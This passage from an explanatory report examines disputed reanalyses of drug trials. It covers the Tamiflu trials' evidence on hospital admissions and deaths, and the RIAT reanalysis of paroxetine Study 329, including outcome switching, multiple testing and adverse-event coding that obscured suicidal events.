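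A later meta-analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023), allows a more direct test because it applied both approaches to the same Roche trials. It found a risk ratio for hospital admission of 0.50 (0.25 to 0.97) among infected patients and 0.68 (0.40 to 1.14) among everyone treated. If two-thirds of patients are infected, the drug halves their risk and does nothing for the rest, and both groups have the same risk without it, the expected ratio for everyone is 0.67. Dilution by uninfected patients is therefore enough to explain the difference, although the intervals are too wide to rule out some bias as well.

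A doctor whose patient has tested positive should give more weight to the infected-only estimate, and a government deciding whether to give the drug to everyone with a fever, to the estimate for all trial participants. Heneghan calculated that if 30% of those treated had influenza, even Dobson's figure would mean only about three fewer hospital admissions per 1,000 people treated.

### What counts as a complication

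Dilution explains only part of the disagreement about admissions. It would raise Dobson's risk ratio from 0.37 to about 0.58, but the Cochrane estimate for everyone treated works out at about 0.92. The two groups seem to have counted different events. In another letter excerpted by CEBM, Ryan Radecki compared five trials for which both groups had used the same populations and found that their admission counts differed.

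The trials were not set up to count hospital admissions, though these should be among the easier outcomes to count. Hanula and colleagues had to read the narratives of serious adverse events in the study reports, which were by then in a public database, pick out the patients who had gone to hospital, and match their identification numbers to the laboratory results. Neither side in the 2015 dispute had published a patient-by-patient list that would let readers see which admissions the other had missed.

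Dobson and colleagues counted chest complications only if they led to antibiotics and began more than 48 hours after random assignment. According to a letter by Kenji Kubo and colleagues, these were 143 cases of bronchitis, 30 of pneumonia and five of unspecified chest infection. Antibiotics do little for most bronchitis, so the outcome partly measures doctors' prescribing habits. The trials were double-blind, so doctors are unlikely to have prescribed less because they knew a patient was on Tamiflu. But patients who feel better a day sooner are less likely to go back and ask for antibiotics.

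Fewer courses of antibiotics would be a benefit, but that isn't the same as less pneumonia, and official guidance had confused the two. In 2011 the CDC wrote that Tamiflu had roughly halved the risk of "pneumonia" in Kaiser's pooled trials. In an *Erratum* (2017), it corrected this to "lower respiratory tract complications leading to antibiotic use" and added that its recommendations had not changed.

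The 48-hour rule also came from Kaiser's paper. Kaiser and colleagues reasoned that the drug could not prevent a complication that was already developing. That is plausible, but a patient who starts Tamiflu today can also develop early complications, and leaving them out makes the relative benefit look larger than the patient can expect. Heneghan objected that the rule departs from the intention-to-treat principle, under which analysts normally count every event after random assignment.

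The Cochrane reviewers were less strict about their own findings on harm. In *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza*, an assessment for the Science Media Centre, a statistician noted that the reviewers' psychiatric result in the prevention trials was significant only when they counted events after treatment had ended. Dobson and colleagues found no psychiatric effect in the treatment trials. Hanula and colleagues, who included some newer trials, counted psychiatric events in 12 of 2,247 patients on Tamiflu and 16 of 1,758 on placebo, which does not support the earlier warning at the standard treatment dose.

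### Newer trials in outpatients

Hanula and colleagues combined 15 trials with 6,166 infected outpatients, including trials funded by the European Commission and US government agencies. The risk ratio for hospital admission was 0.79 (interval 0.48 to 1.29). Roche's trials had a ratio of 0.50, so the others must have had a ratio of about 1.3, though with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.7.

Hanula and colleagues suggest three reasons why the newer trials may have found less benefit. These trials used PCR, a sensitive genetic test that also picks up mild infections and leftover virus. The antibody problem could have made Tamiflu look more effective in the older trials. Resistance to the drug also rose, from 0.3% of samples in the early 2000s to 3.6% in 2008–2013. Chance is another possible explanation, because so few people went to hospital.

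They concluded with "moderate certainty" that Tamiflu has little or no effect on hospital admissions. This is reasonable in absolute terms. Only 0.8% of patients in the comparison groups were admitted, so a risk ratio of 0.79 means about two fewer admissions per 1,000 people treated. But the conclusion is too confident about the relative effect, because the interval includes a halving of the risk. For people at high risk of complications, who have the most to gain, the risk ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.82.

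A trial would need about 27,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in a 0.8% risk of hospital admission. If it enrolled only people with a 5% risk, about 4,200 in each group would be enough. Reanalysing the existing records cannot make up for the shortage of participants.

Databases of ordinary patients are large enough to study hospital admissions, but doctors decide who gets the drug. *Association of antiviral use for influenza among non-severe cases with subsequent hospitalization* (Kitano, Tsuzuki and Yoshida, 2026) found 24% fewer admissions among outpatients who took an antiviral (risk ratio 0.76, 95% CI 0.68 to 0.85). This is close to the estimate from the trials, but the narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for other possible differences between people who get a prescription and those who do not.

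### Patients already in hospital

Some of the strongest objections to the 2014 review concerned patients it did not cover. Peter Openshaw, a respiratory specialist who had received fees from GSK and other drug companies, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane Review on Tamiflu and Relenza* that trials in mostly healthy adults with seasonal influenza could not guide treatment in a pandemic. He and the virologist Wendy Barclay thought that observational studies from 2009 and 2010 showed that the drugs saved lives. The largest of these, which Roche funded, combined records of more than 29,000 hospital patients from 78 studies. Adults who started treatment within 48 hours of first symptoms had half the odds of dying that untreated adults had (odds ratio 0.50, 95% CI 0.37 to 0.67).

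Such studies are vulnerable to survivor bias, because a patient has to live long enough to receive the drug. Suppose 100 people arrive in hospital and ten die on the first day, before treatment. The next day doctors give a useless drug to 45 of the remaining 90, and nine people in each group die. Because the ten early deaths count as untreated, the death rate is 20% among the treated (9 of 45) and 35% among the untreated (19 of 55), for an odds ratio of 0.47. Other biases can work in the opposite direction, for instance if doctors save the drug for the sickest patients. The large study adjusted for timing, other illnesses and each patient's likelihood of being treated, but critics were not satisfied that this was enough.

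Jonathan Nguyen-Van-Tam, one of those researchers, and two colleagues wrote that they did not dismiss the Cochrane findings, in a letter quoted in CEBM's *Van Tam et al's reply to Cochrane reviewers is published* (2014). They argued that the trials had enrolled mostly healthy people with mild illness and were too small to show an effect on severe disease. The Cochrane reviewers replied that the lower risk of bias in randomised trials was "not debatable", according to CEBM (2014). Both points are correct. A trial in people with mild influenza provides little evidence about whether the drug saves lives in intensive care, but that gap does not make the observational studies more reliable.

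In 2016, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* argued that a placebo trial in severely ill patients would be unethical because Tamiflu was already their standard treatment. Ten years later, REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe lung infections, reported on adults in intensive care whom it had randomly assigned to receive the drug or not. The comparison covered 443 patients who needed organ support, according to the committee that monitors RECOVERY, another large trial (RECOVERY trial DMC, 2026). Tamiflu did not reduce deaths within 90 days, and the statisticians estimated a 98% to 99% probability that it increased them (Berry, 2026, *REMAP-CAP Results*). Australian intensive care units were advised to pause its use in critically ill patients, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*.

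That probability concerns only the direction of the effect. Its size is uncertain with 443 patients, and results that stand out at an interim analysis tend to be exaggerated. ContagionLive (2026) also raises the possibility that treatment came too late to help, in which case earlier treatment might still work. Even so, the trial is better evidence about critically ill patients than the observational studies, and its result went in the opposite direction. RECOVERY has been testing the drug in a broader group of hospital patients. Observational studies of such patients still favour Tamiflu. One described by CHEST Physician found that 1.2% of treated patients moved to intensive care, compared with 2.0% of the others.

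### What the health agencies advise

The World Health Organization has become more sceptical of oseltamivir. In 2017 it moved the drug from the "core" to the "complementary" part of its list of essential medicines because of doubts about its effectiveness (Shim, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *Rate of use and effectiveness of oseltamivir in the treatment of influenza*). Its 2024 treatment guidelines advise against the drug for non-severe influenza and conditionally recommend it for severe influenza, a recommendation that predates the REMAP-CAP results.

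The CDC has been more favourable throughout. Its guidance for the 2025–26 season recommended prompt antiviral treatment for anyone with suspected or confirmed influenza who was in hospital, severely ill or at high risk of complications, with oseltamivir as the usual choice in hospital. The CDC gives more weight than the WHO does to observational studies and to results in infected patients.

Neither agency disputes that Tamiflu shortens influenza by about a day and makes some people vomit. Access to the full record settled those points, and also showed that the trials counted a case as pneumonia if an investigator had recorded it as pneumonia. The agencies still disagree about the drug's effect on hospital admissions and deaths, because Roche's trials collected very little evidence on either. Results from the RECOVERY trial are more likely to resolve that disagreement than another analysis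 of the same files.

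## What did the reanalysis of paroxetine Study 329 find?

In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues concluded that paroxetine had worked no better than placebo in Study 329, and that it had caused psychiatric harms that readers of the 2001 paper could easily have missed. The Cochrane reviewers had worked mainly from Roche's reports on its trials, whereas Le Noury's team examined a single trial in more detail, including the forms that clinics had filled in for about a third of the patients.

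### The trial and the paper

Between April 1994 and March 1997, psychiatrists at 12 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 with major depression. Their current episodes had lasted more than a year on average. The investigators excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during the current episode. A computer-generated list assigned 93 patients to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and every patient also had a weekly supportive session.

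The main measure was the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which a clinician scores symptoms from 0 to 52. Patients started at about 19. The protocol's two primary outcomes were the average fall in the score and the share of patients who "responded", meaning their score at least halved or dropped to 8 or less.

Keller, Ryan and colleagues concluded in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (2001) that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". In a Brown University press release, *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), Keller called the results the "first substantial evidence" of a safe and effective antidepressant for adolescents. No antidepressant was then approved for depression in teenagers, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses.

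*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) cites a figure from the New York attorney general's office of more than two million US paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002. The office's 2004 lawsuit also led to the release of the rosiglitazone results. It is unknown how many of the paroxetine prescriptions the published paper on Study 329 prompted, but GSK had told its sales representatives that the trial showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". An FDA reviewer who examined the trial in 2002 considered it "a failed trial" because neither drug had beaten placebo.

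According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the Study 329 paper from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors. The Study 329 paper credits her with "editorial assistance" and states that each author had access to the data and approved the manuscript. Both accounts can be true, because the authors could have had access to the data without checking the summary against it.

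### Restoring an abandoned trial

The case against the paper's efficacy claim was public well before 2015. Lawyers suing GSK had obtained about 10,000 pages of documents and hired the psychiatrist Jon Jureidini to review them. In *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (2008), Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield used the part that became public to show that the published outcomes did not match those in the protocol. But this critique appeared in another journal, and doctors still had no corrected report of the trial.

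*Restoring invisible and abandoned trials*, a 2013 call by Doshi, Dickersin and colleagues, launched the initiative of the same name (RIAT), which was meant to supply that report. Doshi and colleagues held about 178,000 pages of company documents released through lawsuits and freedom of information requests. They considered a trial abandoned if nobody was working to publish it, or if others had documented errors in the published account and its authors had not corrected them.

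Under their proposal, the sponsor has 30 days to say it will publish or correct the trial and a year to do so. After that, outsiders may write the paper. The rule has no legal force, and the outsiders still need a journal willing to publish their work.

Outsiders who republish a trial must follow the analyses in its protocol and label any others as exploratory. They must also release the underlying data and complete an audit record showing which pages of the study report they used for each part of the new paper. These conditions are meant to keep the reanalysts from choosing convenient outcomes, which they usually accuse the original authors of doing.

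The 2013 call named Study 329 as an example. GSK did not offer to correct it, so Le Noury's team wrote an analysis plan, which GSK approved that December. As far as they knew, they were the first outside team to republish a misreported trial under the scheme. Some of them were already involved in the dispute over paroxetine. Jureidini was one, and David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over the drug. The team acknowledged that doubts about the 2001 paper had brought some of them together, and gave this as a reason for following the company's protocol closely.

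*Restoring Study PRGF*, a later restoration of a trial of a knee arthritis treatment, notes that entirely independent researchers have reanalysed only a few randomised trials.

### No significant benefit on any planned outcome

| Primary outcome at eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P value, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in HAM-D score | 10.7 points | 9.0 points | 9.1 points | 0.20 |
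| Patients who responded | 67% | 59% | 55% | 0.27 |

Depression scores fell considerably on all three treatments. They fell 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on placebo, but the protocol had set four points as the smallest clinically meaningful difference. There was no significant difference in any of the six secondary outcomes either.

About a quarter of the patients on paroxetine and on placebo left before week eight, so the result could depend on how analysts handle the missing scores. Le Noury and colleagues followed the protocol's method of carrying forward each patient's last score. They also ran the analysis with only the patients who stayed, and again with a more modern method that estimates the missing scores statistically. The P value for the HAM-D score was between 0.20 and 0.26 with all three methods.

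The trial missed its primary outcomes, as even the original paper's main table shows. No hidden data were needed to see this, because GSK's statisticians and its critics had the same numbers for those outcomes.

The trial was large enough to detect a four-point difference in scores. The company had planned for 100 patients per group but recruited slowly, and some of the study drugs passed their expiry date. A check on 189 patients, done without revealing their treatment, showed that scores varied less than expected, so the company lowered the target. With less variation, 90 patients per group gave about a 92% chance of detecting that difference.

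The standard errors in the reanalysis imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points for the difference between paroxetine and placebo. For the response rate, the interval runs from about 3 percentage points worse with paroxetine to 26 better. Le Noury and colleagues describe paroxetine as "ineffective" in this trial, which is a little too strong. The trial gave no reliable evidence of a benefit and made one of the planned size unlikely, but it could not exclude a benefit of one or two points.

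Later evidence has not supported the efficacy claim. *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents* also found no significant difference from placebo on either primary outcome.

### Where the four positive results came from

| Outcome | In the protocol? | P value, paroxetine against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HAM-D total score | Primary | 0.13 |
| Response (score halved, or 8 or less) | Primary | 0.11 |
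| Depression items of a diagnostic interview (K-SADS-L) | Secondary | 0.07 |
| Average rating of overall improvement | Secondary | 0.09 |
| Everyday independence | Secondary | 0.15 |
| Self-perception | Secondary | 0.54 |
| Effect of illness on daily life | Secondary | 0.46 |
| Relapse after the first eight weeks | Secondary | 0.24 |
| HAM-D score of 8 or less | No | 0.02 |
| HAM-D depressed mood item | No | 0.001 |
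| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | No | 0.05 |
| "Much" or "very much" improved overall | No | 0.02 |

The P values come from Jureidini and colleagues. All the protocol outcomes except relapse slightly favoured paroxetine, which may explain why people close to the trial believed the drug worked. James McCafferty, a GSK scientist and one of the original paper's authors, later said the analysis had shown a strong trend and "we were looking for corroborative evidence".

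The paper lists eight depression outcomes. Four are from the protocol, and the other four are the positive ones. Keller and colleagues wrote that they had declared the non-primary depression outcomes in advance, but no one has found the analysis plan that would confirm this. Two of the four positive outcomes seem to have been on the company's list by the time it analysed the data. The K-SADS-L mood item does not appear in any known document until at least eight months after the company learned which treatment each patient had received.

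A HAM-D score of 8 or less is the most instructive of the four because it closely resembles a primary outcome. Anyone who reaches it has also responded, but a patient whose score falls from 24 to 11 has responded without reaching it.

| | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responded | 60 of 90 (67%) | 48 of 87 (55%) | 12 points | 0.11 |
| Of these, still above 8 | 3 | 8 | | |
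| Score of 8 or less | 57 of 90 (63%) | 40 of 87 (46%) | 17 points | 0.02 |

Switching from response to the stricter outcome removes 11 patients from the tally, eight of whom were on placebo, and turns a nonsignificant result into a significant one. The stricter outcome is a sensible measure of recovery, and another company might have chosen it at the start. But GSK's analysts could see both results before one was chosen for emphasis in the paper.

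Early drafts called the stricter outcome "remission". A reviewer for *JAMA*, the first journal to receive the paper, pointed out that the definitions of remission and response overlapped, and *JAMA* rejected the paper in October 1999. By April 2000 the word "remission" had been removed from the draft, but the remission figures remained where a reader would expect the response figures. The published text lists response, "i.e. primary outcome measure", among the outcomes on which paroxetine beat placebo, although the paper's own table gives a P value of 0.11 for response. A 2007 systematic review repeated the claim that the trial had succeeded on one of its two primary outcomes.

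### How many chances did paroxetine have?

Jureidini and colleagues counted at least 19 outcomes that the company had tested in addition to the eight in the protocol. If a drug has no effect, testing eight independent outcomes at the 5% level gives a 34% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁸), and testing 27 gives a 75% chance (1 − 0.95²⁷).

On average, 27 such tests would produce 1.35 false positives, and paroxetine had four positive results. A useless drug would get at least four only about 4% of the time if the outcomes were independent, but they were far from independent. They described the same patients, and several reused answers from the same questionnaires, so one chance difference between the groups could produce several positive results. The real number of tests was also larger than 27. The study report compared two drugs with placebo on 28 variables, each in two versions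 of the data, making 112 comparisons.

A simple correction for testing 27 outcomes is to divide the 5% threshold by 27, which gives 0.0019. Three of the four positive results clearly fail this test. The fourth, the HAM-D mood item, passes with a P value of 0.001. That result may not be due to chance, but it concerns only one of the scale's 17 items, and the two groups ended about half a point apart on it. It was a reason to run another trial with mood as a planned outcome, but far too little evidence to call the drug effective.

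The company also skipped an overall test that the protocol required. Three treatment groups make three possible pairs, and three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The protocol therefore allowed analysts to compare individual pairs only if a test of all three groups first found a significant difference. The study report and the paper gave only the comparisons of each drug with placebo and did not mention the overall test.

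The omission changed nothing for the primary outcomes, because paroxetine also failed the direct comparison with placebo. It mattered more for the added outcomes. A simple chi-squared test on the paper's figures gives overall P values of 0.052 for a HAM-D score of 8 or less and 0.051 for overall improvement. Both narrowly missed the threshold, so under the protocol's rule the company could not have compared paroxetine with placebo on either outcome.

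Statisticians disagree about whether such a rule is necessary, as Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge. Keller and colleagues wrote that a traditional three-group comparison would have needed a threshold of 0.0167, but argued that their trial was not meant to compare the two drugs with each other. That is a reasonable defence of testing each drug against placebo, but it does not justify replacing the outcomes. Replacing them was the more serious fault, because without the added outcomes the paper would have had no positive result to report.

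### Counting the adverse events again

The adverse event totals for paroxetine (265 in the paper, 338 in the study report and 481 in the reanalysis) are counts of different things, so they don't show that the paper left out almost half of the events.

| What the count includes | Paroxetine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| The paper: terms that affected at least 5% of a treatment group | 265 | 207 |
| The study report, as totalled in the reanalysis | 338 | 277 |
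| The same, with the study report's "other" category | 459 | 307 |
| The reanalysis, without the tapering and follow-up period | 434 | 320 |
| The reanalysis, with that period | 481 | 330 |
| The same, with events found only in the case report forms | 504 | 340 |

The 265 is the sum of the paroxetine column in the paper's table, which gives the number of patients with each problem, so a patient who had three headaches counts once. The 338 is probably too low because Le Noury and colleagues left the study report's "other" category out of the totals for paroxetine and placebo, though they included it for imipramine. If the figures in that category are right, the company had already counted about as many events during the eight weeks as the reanalysts did.

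What changed was the description of the events. The reanalysts' breakdown shows where the excess on paroxetine lay:

| Type of event after recoding | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) | Events per patient, relative to placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 103 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Digestive | 112 | 79 | 1.3 |
| Cardiovascular, including dizziness | 44 | 32 | 1.3 |
| Neurological, including headache | 101 | 77 | 1.2 |
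| Respiratory | 42 | 39 | 1.0 |
| Other | 79 | 79 | 0.9 |

Patients on paroxetine had four times as many psychiatric events as those on placebo, and about 1.2 times as many of all other events combined. Neither the paper nor the study report had a psychiatric category, so readers could not have made this comparison from their tables.

The team coded the adverse events blind, to try to prevent critics of the drug from finding psychiatric events because they were looking for them. A research assistant who took no part in the coding copied the investigators' original words into spreadsheets, and Le Noury and Healy assigned the new terms before anyone added the drug names. The original investigators' own ratings also showed more severe psychiatric events on paroxetine than on placebo, 32 against six.

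### How the suicidal events disappeared from view

The paper obscured suicidal thoughts and acts largely because the company's coding dictionary classed them as "emotional lability". The paper's table lists emotional lability, which a doctor might well take to mean moodiness, in six patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. According to Jureidini and colleagues, investigators had rated five of the six paroxetine cases as severe, and all five patients had harmed themselves or reported new suicidal thoughts. The study report's narratives described three more such patients whom the company had not coded under emotional lability.

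The 5% cut-off could hide a common problem if coders spread it over several terms. Suppose that 12 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, or 13%, become agitated. If the company codes four of them as "agitation", four as "anxiety" and four as "hyperkinesia", each term covers 4.3% of the group, and no term appears in the table unless it is more common in another group. Le Noury and colleagues warn that agitation could be split across five different terms.

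Grouping psychiatric events with headache and dizziness also obscured the excess of psychiatric events on paroxetine. Apart from headache and dizziness, there were 61 "nervous system" events on paroxetine, of which 40 were sleepiness, insomnia or tremor. The other 21 were emotional lability, hostility and nervousness, compared with six such events on placebo.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine | Placebo | P value (Fisher's exact test) |
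|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Study report | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Reanalysis without three debatable paroxetine cases | 8 | 2 | 0.10 |

Le Noury and colleagues did not calculate P values for harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them. The trial was designed to measure depression scores, and a real difference in a rare harm can easily fail to reach significance. Calculating P values is still useful for showing how much the result depends on a few patients. Chance is a plausible explanation for the difference with the paper's counts and a poor one with the reanalysts' counts, but three disputed cases are enough to make it plausible again.

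In the second adolescent trial, suicidal events occurred in 4.4% of patients on paroxetine and 2.1% on placebo. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.45 to 10.33, so the result is compatible with an increase but adds little certainty.

The reanalysis also changed the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. The study report attributed no withdrawals to suicidality and described six on paroxetine only as an adverse event "including intercurrent illness". After reading the case report forms, the reanalysts attributed five withdrawals on paroxetine and one on placebo to suicidality. One of the five is questionable because the patient, a 16-year-old girl, attempted suicide three days after stopping the drug, and the team's later paper dates the attempt to day 122, more than two months after the eight-week phase ended.

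The 2001 paper disclosed some evidence of harm. Its text reports serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo. For five of the 11, it lists "emotional lability", followed by "suicidal ideation/gestures" in brackets. That paragraph alone could have alarmed a careful reader, but the abstract left it out and gave only the rates of withdrawal for adverse effects, 9.7% on paroxetine and 6.9% on placebo.

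The paragraph also played down the drug's role. McCafferty's draft of July 1999 reported that investigators considered worsening depression, emotional lability, headache and hostility to be related or possibly related to treatment. The published version listed only one event, a patient's headache, as related to paroxetine. The investigators' opinions were a weak basis for reassurance in any case. One investigator knew that a suicidal patient was on placebo but recorded the event as "definitely related" to treatment, reasoning that the treatment had not worked.

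The comparison with imipramine made paroxetine look easier to tolerate. Nearly a third of the patients on imipramine stopped because of adverse effects, many of them heart problems. The average imipramine dose was 206 mg a day, compared with 140 mg in six of the company's earlier trials in adults.

### Reading 77,000 pages through a "periscope"

The study report was enough to reanalyse efficacy and recode most of the adverse events. But some events in its patient narratives were missing from its listings, so the reanalysts asked GSK for the case report forms as well. GSK let them view all 275 forms, but only through a remote desktop.

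The reanalysis team had to read the case report forms through GSK's remote desktop interface, which they called the "periscope". Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, complained that they had to enter several passwords repeatedly and could use only the software inside the interface. The forms appeared one page at a time, and the team could not print, annotate or sort them, or prepare sets for several people to code independently, so in practice one person did nearly all the reading. GSK's chief medical officer replied that he was sorry about their difficulties and that the company had worked hard on the system (Shannon (2014), in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis*).

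The team had no funding and read only 93 of the forms, which took about a thousand hours, or 11 hours each. Reading the whole set would have taken nearly 3,000 hours. They chose the forms of the 85 patients who had withdrawn during the eight weeks and of eight others known to have become suicidal. The team saw no pattern in which pages were missing from these forms. In one form, a single inserted sheet stated that pages 114 to 223 were missing.

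| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms read | 31 | 40 | 22 |
| Adverse events in the forms | 159 | 257 | 77 |
| Of these, missing from the study report's listings | 23 (14%) | 17 (7%) | 10 (13%) |

Copying errors lost events at almost the same rate on paroxetine and placebo, so they did not distort the overall comparison. They may have distorted the comparison of psychiatric events, because 12 of the 23 events missing on paroxetine were psychiatric, compared with four of the ten missing on placebo. These numbers are small, and the patients were not a random sample, but the team found the same pattern when it later read the forms of every patient who stayed in the trial after week eight.

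### After week eight

Patients who had responded could continue on the same treatment for another six months. The company never published this continuation phase, so any event it assigned to the phase was effectively absent from the literature. *Study 329 continuation phase* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2016) was the first published report of the phase. In the paroxetine group, nine of the 24 psychiatric events were in the case report forms but not in the study report, compared with seven of the 128 other events.

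Only 119 patients entered this phase, and 43 completed it. Of those who had responded at some point in the trial, 41% relapsed on paroxetine and 21% on placebo. The comparison is weak because patients who respond to a drug and stay on it are no longer a random group, and because the team counted some suicidal events as relapses. It does not support long-term use.

The results for patients coming off the drug are more informative. The protocol recommended reducing the dose over 7 to 17 days without telling patients or doctors what was in the capsules.

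| Severe adverse events per 100 patient-weeks | Paroxetine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| First eight weeks | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Next six months | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| While tapering off | 14.3 | 0.8 |

Patients tapering off paroxetine had severe events at a higher rate than at any other time, while those tapering off placebo had almost none. Five of the 23 suicide-related events on paroxetine occurred during the taper, which made up only 7% of the time the team tracked. No suicide-related events occurred during the placebo taper. The rates are rough because the clinics often didn't record the date of the last dose, and in those cases the team assumed a two-week taper, but withdrawal effects are still the most likely explanation.

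## How was the Study 329 reanalysis answered, and why does the 2001 paper still stand?

On 16 September 2015, the day the reanalysis appeared in the *BMJ*, nine of the 2001 paper's 22 authors sent journalists and professional organisations a letter rejecting it. Healy (2015) printed the letter in *Study 329* with his own first answer. Ten of the original authors later signed a longer response in the *BMJ*, and the reanalysts replied in February 2016. Neither side disputes the trial's results on its primary outcomes, but they disagree about the outcomes added later, the harms, and whether the reanalysts were too partisan to judge them.

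### The added outcomes

The nine authors wrote that they, not the company, had added several measures of depression before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. By then, they said, specialists had agreed that the HAM-D assessed mood poorly in younger patients. They argued that the disagreement about benefit "rests entirely on the arbitrary dismissal of our secondary outcome measures".

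Keller and his colleagues were right about where the disagreement lies, but the 2001 paper's conclusion would still fail if a document confirmed their account of when they chose the outcomes. Paroxetine did not beat placebo on either primary outcome, and four positive results among at least 27 uncorrected tests were weak evidence even by the standards of the 1990s.

Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, pointed out that the stated reason does not match the changes. None of the discarded secondary outcomes used the HAM-D, while two of the four positive additions did. The reanalysts also objected that the four added measures reached significance only in the eighth and final week, a pattern they said no known antidepressant shows. This argument is weaker, because a benefit that builds slowly could first reach significance in the last week.

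### The harms

The letter's defence of the harms data was that MedDRA, the reanalysts' coding dictionary, was not available when the company did the study. This justifies the company's choice of dictionary, but anyone who reads the investigators' original words can see without MedDRA that "emotional lability" was a poor label for suicidal thoughts and acts. Healy asked whether the company's dictionary had required that term or offered an alternative, and whether any of the original investigators still had a copy.

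The dictionary also cannot explain why headaches, listed under "body as a whole" in the study report, moved to "nervous system" in the paper, next to the psychiatric events. In the study report, patients on paroxetine had 2.4 times as many nervous system events per person as those on placebo. In the paper, which also left out rarer events, they had 1.7 times as many.

The original authors had a stronger case when they complained of a double standard. The reanalysts had demanded statistical significance for benefits but ran no tests on harms. Healy answered that no trial is designed to detect harms adequately. That is true, but the reanalysis should still have included confidence intervals, as the letter suggested, to show how uncertain the counts are.

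In the reanalysts' figures, suicidal or self-injurious behaviour was 9.5 percentage points more common on paroxetine than on placebo, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 18 points by a standard method. Without the three debatable cases, the difference was 6.3 points, with an interval of about −1 to 14. The rate was still higher on paroxetine, but this trial alone is not enough to establish whether the drug caused the excess.

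The longer response in the *BMJ* also cited a reanalysis by Bridge and colleagues that found no significant difference in suicidality between paroxetine and placebo. The reanalysts replied that Bridge's team had relied on the 2001 paper. If so, their result cannot confirm the paper's counts.

### Could critics of the drug code its harms fairly?

Healy and Jureidini had both done paid or expert work for people suing GSK, which Le Noury and colleagues disclosed. Healy was also one of the two people who coded the adverse events.

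The coders did not see the drug names, which protects well against bias for most of the roughly 1,500 adverse events, but probably less well for the suicidal patients, because the study report and the critique published in 2008 had already discussed several of them.

One person coded each event and the other checked it. The team did not report how often they agreed, but that figure would have meant little, since a checker who sees the first answer is likely to accept it. Two people coding separately would have been better. The team instead posted the investigators' words and its own codes so that anyone could redo the work, and invited GSK and others to argue for different codes. In their letter, the nine authors criticise the general approach but do not identify any event as wrongly coded.

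The non-random choice of case report forms affects only the estimate of how many adverse events the company's listings missed, because the efficacy results and the main count of adverse events came from records covering every patient.

The letter also argued that there was no agreed method for such a reanalysis, and that nobody could "definitively say they got it right". Healy agreed and called this the main reason to publish trial data.

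### What GSK told the FDA and prosecutors

*You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* (Healy, 2026) reports that GSK submitted Study 329 and two other paediatric depression trials to the FDA in 2002 and described all three as negative. In a letter that Healy quoted in The BMJ's *Rapid responses* (2015), the FDA agreed that Study 329 had not shown efficacy and that "it would not be useful to describe these negative trials in the labeling". Doctors who read the 2001 paper, which called the drug effective, would therefore have found nothing on the label to contradict it.

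Healy also describes a company document from October 1998, made public at an FDA hearing in February 2004. By his account, the company acknowledged in it that Study 329 and a second adolescent trial did not show that paroxetine worked, and proposed publishing the favourable parts of Study 329 for commercial reasons. Healy is a party to the dispute, but the 2002 correspondence with the FDA supports his central claim that the company knew the trial was negative.

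In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people on antidepressants. The warning covers the whole class and cites pooled trials in which the risk of such thoughts or behaviour was about 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo, with no suicides. It therefore did not depend on how anyone coded Study 329. The warning is still controversial. Pies (2026) argues in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that patient-level studies show no increase in completed suicide among the young. Both findings can be correct, since most people who have suicidal thoughts or harm themselves do not die by suicide.

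The warning also limited how much the reanalysis could change prescribing. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* predicted little effect, because doctors had known of the risk for more than a decade.

In July 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges over several of its drugs. It pleaded guilty to misbranding paroxetine, which it had promoted for patients under 18 without FDA approval. It also pleaded guilty to withholding certain safety data on rosiglitazone from the FDA, including data from some post-approval studies, but did not admit in that plea that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks.

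The government also accused the company of helping to prepare, publish and distribute "a misleading medical journal article", meaning the 2001 paper. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* lists this among the allegations that the settlement resolved. The paroxetine offence was misbranding, so critics go too far when they call the case a conviction for misreporting the trial, as they sometimes do. Le Noury and colleagues report that GSK later told them it did "not agree that the article is false, fraudulent or misleading".

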